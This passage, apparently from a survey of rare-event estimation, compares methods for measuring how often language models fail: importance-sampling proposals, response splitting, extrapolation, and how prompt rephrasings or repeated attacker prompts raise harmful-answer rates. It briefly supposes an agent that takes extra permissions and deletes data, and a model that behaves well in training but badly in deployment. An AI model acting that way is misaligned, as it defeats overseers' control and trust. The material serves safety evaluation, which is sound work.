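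These savings look much larger than the 10- to 20-fold savings of Angell and colleagues, but mostly because the events are rarer. At the rarity where Angell and colleagues could check their estimates, training a proposal for each event would probably take more computation than it saved. Angell and colleagues' method needs no such training, but it needs examples of the behaviour to build and tune its proposal, so Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They tested a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues that makes random changes to whole responses. It was accurate for moderately rare events but never found an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

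The method of Yang and colleagues needs a differentiable score that increases as the event becomes more likely, instead of examples. This score is easy to write down for a single token. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring only the delete command. A score that is too broad wastes draws, while one that omits some ways of failing can produce a proposal that misses them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size can't reveal these missing modes.

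The longest responses in these tests had 50 tokens. Errors in the weights compound with every token, as they do when a proposal generates disturbances step by step, so estimation would be much harder for responses of several hundred tokens.

### Splitting a response partway

Liu and colleagues avoid importance weights by sampling only from the original model. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at fixed points, and copy the promising ones, much as Innes and Ramamoorthy restart traffic simulations partway. Copying a partial response is easy because a language model can continue from the text so far alone.

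Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look likely to end in failure. The algorithm might replace these two with 50 copies of weight 0.0004 each, and the other 98 with 50 copies of weight 0.0196 each, so that each group keeps its total weight. At the end, the estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the responses that failed. The algorithm uses the model's internal activations to predict which responses are likely to fail. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but leave it unbiased.

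If engineers later change the definition of failure, for example by setting a stricter threshold for the judge, they can also use the same responses to get an unbiased estimate. A proposal trained for the old definition, by contrast, may rarely produce failures that meet the new one. However, many of the copies share the same opening, so they carry less information than independent responses, and a failure that gives no early sign is as hard to find as before.

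*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate by extrapolating from versions of the model that fail more often. In one test, a direct count found 8 failures in 100,000 responses. The error bands are based on a straight-line trend, so they could be too narrow when the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

### Which prompts should count?

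The mathematics of proposals, weights and stages carries over from vehicles almost unchanged. For one fixed prompt, language models are easier to test than vehicles because the disturbance model is exact and engineers can run the real system instead of a simulation. Both advantages disappear when the prompts vary or the model acts in the world. Angell and colleagues note that estimating failures over a whole conversation would require a simulated user. Testing an agent that runs commands also requires a simulated computer or website, which may differ from the real one.

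Engineers can record traffic and measure sensor errors for vehicles, but none of the prompt distributions in these studies represents how people use a chatbot. Wu and Hilton used strings of independent tokens that no user would type, and they suggest using the output of another generative model instead. Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of harmful requests, and would like to model ordinary users and estimate failure rates from that model.

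The choice matters because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. If one prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 19% and all the others one in a million, the average would be about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the rare wording. A test with 100 random prompts would miss that wording about 90% of the time.

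Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst prompt among n new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with Q(x) at most τ, the probability that at least one of the n exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 prompts will. The forecasts worked well when F was estimated from 30% of the rephrased requests and tested on the other 70%. But the description suggests that the individual wordings were split at random. In that case, nearly every request had wordings in both parts, so the test shows little about new kinds of request.

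The average over prompts is even less informative when users are hostile. An attacker looks for a prompt with a high Q(x), just as someone sending a truck false position signals looks for ones that work, and can send that prompt many times. If Q(x) is 10⁻⁴, an attacker who sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Wu and Hilton discuss a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input some probability. It could help detect a model that behaves well in training and badly in deployment, provided catastrophe is defined so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident. But if 20 tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from the 48,262 in their models' vocabulary, any particular prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. A failure that only one prompt triggers would be equally rare under this distribution, even if an attacker could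 trigger it every time. The methods tested so far estimate probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, so they can't distinguish such a model from a safe one.

Until such methods exist, ordinary and hostile use need separate tests. For ordinary use, engineers can average Q(x) over a random sample of recorded prompts, and repeat this as users' prompts change. For hostile use, they can search for the prompt with the highest Q(x), but the highest value they find is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.
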